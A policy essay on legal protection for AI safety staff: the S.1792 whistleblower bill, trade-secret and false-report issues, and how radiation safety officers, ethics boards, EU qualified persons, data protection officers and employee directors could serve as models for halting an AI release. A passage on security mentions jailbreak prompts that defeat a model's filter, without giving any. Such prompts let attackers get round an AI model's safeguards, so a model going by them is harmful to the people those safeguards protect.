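| Presumption of retaliation for 90 days after a report | The company would have to show that it acted for another reason |
| Fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation | A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million |
| Temporary immigration protection | A whistleblower could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending |
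| Ban on contracts that discourage reports | A regulator could act before anyone has spoken out |
| Right to refuse unlawful orders | Staff could decline to take part in a release that they reasonably believe breaks the law |

The presumption could matter a great deal in cases like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Under the presumption, OpenAI would have to rebut the inference that it dismissed her for objecting, provided that her objection qualified for protection.

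The right to refuse would come closest to giving staff a say over the release itself. But it would cover only unlawful orders, so it would not help the evaluator in the hospital example. Even where the right applied, the company could ask somebody else to do the work.

### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

A company could fairly object that a protected report may expose its trade secrets. The evaluator might send a congressional office the prompts that defeat the filter and details of how the filter works. S.1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it does not permit staff to steal files. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's exception for confidential reports covers only suspected breaches of the law. If the evaluator reveals a secret to report a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that her act was unlawful and that S.1792 therefore does not protect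 her.

That would undermine the bill in the cases where it goes further than other laws. Congress could fix this by extending the trade secrets exception to every report that S.1792 protects. The EU directive already lets a person lawfully disclose trade secrets if they met the directive's conditions and needed to reveal the secrets to expose the breach. Until Congress acts, an American evaluator would be safer describing the danger and leaving out the technical details.

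Another objection concerns security. Instructions for defeating a safeguard are useful to attackers, and congressional offices may not store them safely. One reply is that officials are a much smaller audience than the public, and that a dedicated channel like the AI Office's can reduce the risk further. The objection is stronger against the AIWI proposal to protect public disclosures when an employee reasonably believes a danger is imminent and serious. That proposal excludes classified information, but jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) are rarely classified. Congress could protect employees who warn the public and still let companies forbid them from publishing the jailbreak itself.

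Some reports will be wrong. A tester may misread a result, or may not know about a safeguard that another team has built. An employee who expects to lose her job might also file a report to make dismissal harder. The reasonable-belief test excludes reports with no basis, and a company could defend itself with records of her poor performance that predate the report. The EU directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports. False alarms would still take up officials' time and could embarrass a company, but they would do much less harm than if every report automatically stopped a release.

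### How often whistleblowers win

The best guide to how S.1792 might work is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which uses the same airline procedure for reports of fraud at listed companies. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years and reported in 2007 that employees had won only 3.6 per cent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that the Labor Department's narrow reading of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the employees in those cases worked for private subsidiaries of listed companies, which the department thought the law did not cover.

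Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and S.1792 avoids that problem by covering private employers from the start. The old figures are therefore probably too pessimistic. They also leave out employees who settled and depend on who chose to complain. But they show how a broad protection can fail if officials read its definitions narrowly, which is a reason to take the dispute over "appropriately respond" seriously.

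Cases can also last more than a decade. The Swiss bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012 after he complained of pressure to skew his reports. He won a jury verdict in 2017, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions. Murray's case is unusually long, but an AI whistleblower might have to wait 180 days just to sue, which is longer than the roughly 110 days between major models.

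Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department can order a company to take an employee back while the case continues if investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. In 2006, however, a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an order under Sarbanes-Oxley. The AIWI analysis proposes court orders that would protect a whistleblower's position during the case.

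Whistleblowers can help the authorities even when they gain little themselves. Luskin reports that their tips accounted for about 70 per cent of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Many of them could claim a share of the money under the False Claims Act. S.1792 offers no such reward, so it may produce fewer reports than that record suggests.

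### What an authority could do about the release

Neither S.1792 nor the EU directive suspends a release while an authority considers a report. The hospital model would still go on sale on Friday unless the company changed its mind or an official had the power and time to intervene.

In the United States, a member of Congress could write to the chief executive or call for a hearing, but no federal official has a clear general power to stop a lawful release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a company that defied it could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The hospital attack would justify an order only if it threatened at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A smaller danger could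 still justify a protected report.

The European Commission already has some of this power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against the companies behind general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These steps are likely to take weeks or months. The directive gives authorities up to three months, or six in justified cases, to tell a whistleblower what they have done.

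An evaluator who wants to affect the launch should therefore report as soon as the first results look bad. If she waits until Monday, officials may still be deciding who should read her message when the model goes on sale on Friday.

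## Safety officers and staff representatives with legal powers in other industries

Under both the American bill and the European directive, a launch can go ahead while officials consider a warning. In some other industries, an insider can block the work. An American hospital must let its radiation safety officer stop unsafe operations, and a European drug company cannot lawfully sell a batch of medicine until a qualified person has certified it. Other laws protect an adviser from dismissal or give staff seats on the board. These rights are weaker than a veto but stronger than what most AI safety staff have.

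### The radiation safety officer

American hospitals that scan or treat patients with radioactive materials need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role. The NRC's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires management to appoint a radiation safety officer and give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems and "stop unsafe operations". The officer accepts the job in writing, and *§ 35.2024 Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the hospital to keep the signed agreement. An inspector can ask to see it if a manager disputes the officer's right to close a treatment room.

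The officer's power to stop work covers all work with radioactive material under the licence, including work already in progress. The officer has no obvious way to enforce a stop in court. But a manager who restarts a dangerous treatment over the officer's objection puts the hospital's licence at risk, and without the licence the hospital cannot give such treatments. Federal law also forbids the hospital from punishing staff for raising nuclear safety concerns.

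Management can replace the officer, but it normally has to amend the licence to name a successor. A qualified stand-in may serve for up to 60 days a year. The NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would extend this to 120 days because hospitals struggle to recruit replacements in time. The longer period would help rural hospitals but would also let management keep a more compliant stand-in for four months. The rule would also require fewer hospitals to have a radiation safety committee. The commission's discussion of these changes does not suggest removing the officer's power to stop operations. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

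An officer with the power to stop work can still fail to prevent harm. At a Veterans Affairs hospital in Philadelphia, doctors made reportable errors in 97 of 116 prostate cancer treatments between 2002 and 2008, often by putting radioactive seeds in the wrong place. The hospital had a radiation safety officer, but the programme ran for six years before anyone stopped it. The NRC fined the Department of Veterans Affairs $227,500 in 2010. No published study appears to have measured how often officers stop work, or how often managers press them not to.

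### The research ethics board

American universities and hospitals must send most federally funded research on people to an ethics board called an institutional review board (IRB). Their officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 46.112 Review by Institution*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same rule to trials of drugs and medical devices under the eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*.

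A board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The institution usually appoints the members and may replace them, but it cannot itself approve a study.

Whether the federal rules require researchers to consult an ethics board depends on who pays for the research and what it tests. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected their emotions. Facebook, a private company, paid for the study itself, so the rules did not require it to consult a board. Much of what AI companies do to their users would fall outside the rules for the same reason.

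Federal officials can punish an institution by stopping its research. In July 2001 they suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study. The university's review board had approved the study, but officials found that neither the board nor the researchers had obtained published reports linking the study drug to lung damage.

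The rule requires approval by "an IRB" without specifying which one, so a company that one board refuses can try another. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this by inventing a surgical gel and a company to make it. Two commercial boards refused the proposed trial, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast closed soon afterwards. The FDA had considered making companies disclose earlier refusals, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it had little evidence that companies were trying other boards after a refusal. The GAO's test showed that a company could do this, but did not show that the practice was common.

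Commercial boards earn fees from the companies whose studies they review, and a board that refuses too often may lose customers. A 2023 GAO report found that commercial boards' share of drug research reviews rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. It also found that the federal office responsible for protecting research volunteers aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year among roughly 2,300 boards, while the FDA averaged 133. University boards have conflicts of interest too. In a survey of 574 board members at academic institutions, about 36 per cent had had a financial relationship with industry in the previous year (Campbell and colleagues, 2006).

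### The qualified person

The EU's Directive 2001/83/EC (consolidated version, EUR-Lex 2019) requires a drug company to have at least one qualified person permanently available. This person needs a university education in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and usually two years' experience of testing medicines. They must register with the national authority or get its approval, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*.

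Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, the qualified person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. If a manager ships an uncertified batch, the missing entry will be obvious, and the company may have to recall the medicine and could lose its authorisation to manufacture.

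The directive does not forbid a company to dismiss a qualified person who refuses to sign. But the company must immediately tell the authority about the unexpected replacement, which gives an inspector a reason to ask questions. It must also find another qualified person willing to sign before it can ship the batch. Finding one is harder because national authorities may suspend a qualified person during disciplinary proceedings, so the replacement would risk their career by certifying a bad batch.

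A resignation also has more effect here than at an AI company. If a drug manufacturer's only qualified person leaves, it cannot release another batch until it finds a successor, however many other scientists it employs.

However, the directive does not require the qualified person to be independent of the owners. An owner with the right qualifications may take the role, much as Anthropic made one of its founders Responsible Scaling Officer. The safeguard is that the qualified person answers personally to the authority.

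The European Parliament approved a replacement for the directive in late 2026, but most of the new rules will not apply until two years after they enter into force, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026). The European Commission's original proposal kept the role of qualified person.

There is little evidence of how qualified persons behave under pressure, and there seems to be no public count of the batches they have refused. The 2018 recall of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, shows what certification can miss. In 2012 a Chinese manufacturer changed how it made the drug, and the new process produced a probable carcinogen. Qualified persons kept certifying medicines containing valsartan for years because the required tests did not cover that impurity.

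### The data protection officer

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the use of personal data and monitors whether the organisation obeys the law. *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires the employer to involve the officer early in every data protection issue and to provide the necessary resources and access. Nobody may give the officer instructions about the advisory and monitoring work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

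A data protection officer cannot veto a project. If she advises against it, management can still proceed, but the company risks a fine if the project breaks data protection law. The officer is also the regulator's contact inside the company. Failing to involve her properly is a separate breach, with a maximum fine of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer*.

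Data protection officers have a legal right to the resources they need for their statutory tasks. A similar right could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received the computing power it was promised. A data protection officer denied promised resources could complain to a regulator, but she would have to show that she needed them for those tasks.

German law adds stronger protection against dismissal. A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can dismiss her only for a reason serious enough to justify ending her contract without notice. This applies even if the dismissal is unrelated to her data protection work, and it continues for a year after she leaves the role. The EU's Court of Justice accepted the German rule in *Leistritz* (2022), a case in which a company had dismissed its officer in a reorganisation that moved her work to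 an outside provider. The German courts held the dismissal invalid.

AI safety staff lacked that protection when their employers reorganised. The protection has limits, though. National law cannot protect an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the judgment. The CJEU ruled in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) that national law also cannot keep an officer with a conflict of interest in place. The officer in that case also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees in a German workplace. The company removed him as data protection officer in 2017, and he won in two German courts. But after the EU ruling, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the two roles were incompatible and that he could not keep the post.

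Regulators have fined companies for giving data protection officers conflicting duties. Belgium's authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 in 2020 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a €525,000 fine against a retail group's subsidiary because its officer was supposed to monitor decisions he had made as a manager elsewhere in the group. Twenty-five European authorities surveyed organisations and their officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Their joint report raised concerns about inadequate resources, conflicts of interest and poor access to top management. Since many officers answered about their own positions, the survey may understate how often employers pressure them.

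### Employee seats on German company boards

German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the management board's members. In companies with more than 500 employees, staff generally elect a third of the supervisory board. In those with more than 2,000, staff elect half, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has an extra vote to break a tie. Shareholders cannot remove the supervisory board members that staff elect.

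In Germany, a supervisory board cannot manage the company, but it must have a list of transactions that need its consent. An AI company there could put model releases on that list. If the board refused consent, management could ask the shareholders to approve the release instead, which would take a three-quarters majority. Shareholders could therefore overrule even a united board, and the other directors can normally outvote the employee directors.

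A special law gives staff directors at Volkswagen more power. The company needs a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board, or 14 of 20 votes, to build or move a factory. Employees hold ten of the seats, so the staff directors can block the decision if they vote together.

Companies can avoid some of these duties by staying below the thresholds or changing their legal form. A German firm can often keep employee representatives off its board as it grows if, while still small, it becomes a European Company, a legal form available throughout the EU.

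The best evidence on minority seats comes from a change in German law in August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations, apart from some family firms, had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Parliament dropped this duty for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after it. Because firms founded in different years may differ anyway, it also makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

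The study found that firms with employee directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machinery, and outsourced less work. Economists had often predicted that owners would invest less if staff had board seats, for fear that employees would later claim the returns as higher wages. The study found no clear increase in wages for comparable workers and no clear effect on profits.

Employee directors with a third of the seats cannot outvote the rest of the board, so if they caused the difference, they must have done so mainly through discussion and access to information. That is encouraging for anyone who wants safety staff on a board without deterring investors. But the study did not measure safety and covered mostly small firms in ordinary businesses. More investment at an AI company might also mean more computing power and faster development.

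Giving staff a right to representation may change little. *Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave staff in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on decision-making bodies. It found at most small benefits for job quality and little effect on how many people quit. Representation can also fail to expose safety problems. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when American regulators revealed in 2015 that the company had fitted cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The representatives had not brought the fraud to light, perhaps because the people who knew about it never told the directors.

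### What an AI equivalent would need

Hospitals and drug companies obey their safety officers partly because they cannot operate without official permission. AI developers generally need no licence to release a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing as one option, but acknowledges that regulation could hold back useful innovation. With licensing, a regulator could withhold a licence from a company that overruled its safety officer. Licensing would also require a well-staffed regulator, and large companies might cope with the cost more easily than new competitors.

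A legislature could require a safety officer's certificate before release instead of adopting full licensing. A court would also need the power to stop an uncertified release, because a large developer could easily afford a fine like California's.

The officer would also need agreed tests. A qualified person checks a batch against a specification that a regulator has approved, whereas AI companies mostly write their own safety frameworks. Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods for AI as "nascent". An outside body could set a minimum list of tests that management could not shorten, but a fixed list can miss dangers, as the valsartan case shows. The officer should therefore also be able to refuse a release when she has reasonable grounds to suspect a danger the tests miss, though this would make her decisions harder for companies to predict.

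A professional body could register officers, investigate complaints and suspend people who sign dishonestly. The risk of suspension would give an officer a personal reason to resist her chief executive. But few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the same few companies, so they might hesitate to discipline a former colleague or a future employer. Qualifications could also go out of date quickly, so the body would have to examine officers' current skills.

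Finally, the law would have to define a release. A batch of medicine leaves the factory once, but a company can deploy an AI model in stages and keep updating it. A workable rule might require certificates for internal use beyond the testing team, for access by outsiders and for any update that substantially increases a model's abilities. Publishing a model for download would need the strictest check because the company cannot reverse it.

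### The case for and against copying each one

The table shows how each arrangement might affect an AI launch planned for Friday if the safety officer or staff representatives objected on Thursday. It assumes a legislature has made the rules binding on AI companies.

| Arrangement | Can the launch lawfully go ahead? | How management might get round the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with power to stop unsafe operations | No, if the operation is unsafe | Dispute the danger or appoint a new officer |
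| Release board with a veto | No | Take the model to a more lenient board |
| Qualified person for AI | No | Find another certifier or call the launch a trial |
| Protected adviser | Yes | Hear the advice and proceed |
| Minority of employee directors | Yes, if the other directors agree | Outvote them |

An officer with the authority to stop work would suit AI testing particularly well, because she could act before a release. Such an officer could have halted the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach without waiting for a committee, though she might have agreed with the OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop. A false alarm could also leave thousands of expensive chips idle. A company might reasonably limit the power to a pause of a few days, after which a board committee would have to decide.

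*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a developer would face when setting up such a board, including how to appoint members and whether to make their decisions binding. An AI institute at Stanford University tried a similar review with research grants, releasing the money only after a panel had considered the risks to society. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) report that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced their project's design. Researchers had a reason to take part because the university could withhold the money, but an AI company that pays for its own work has no such funder.

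A board would bring outsiders into the release decision, but letting companies choose among competing boards would invite the shopping for approval that the GAO demonstrated. A regulator could prevent this by assigning each model to a board and making a refusal binding until the company fixed the problem. Board members would also need access to confidential test results and enough technical knowledge to challenge those results.

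The qualified person offers the clearest check, because the certificate either exists or doesn't. In *Safe before Sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute draw on the FDA's oversight of medicine to argue that a regulator should approve the most powerful AI models before sale. An internal certifier would know the model better than a regulator and could work faster, but she would be under commercial pressure from her employer. The case for copying the qualified person's role is therefore weak until agreed tests and a professional register exist.

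A protected adviser could start work much sooner, because legislators would not first have to decide which tests a model must pass. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board. Legislators could also give the adviser the GDPR's protection against being told how to do her work and Germany's protection against dismissal. Management could still ignore her, but she would keep her job, have access to the next model and be able to contact the regulator directly.

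Employee directors would also have more security than an ordinary adviser. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would have let employees elect at least 40 per cent of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. On a board of nine, that means four seats, which is too few to win an ordinary vote but enough to block a release if the charter required a two-thirds majority. Three seats would not be enough, because the other six directors could approve the release without them.

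Safety staff would be a small minority of the voters, as in a union, so they would still have to persuade colleagues to elect cautious directors. Reserving one seat for safety staff would guarantee them a director, but that director would need three other directors to vote with them to block a release.
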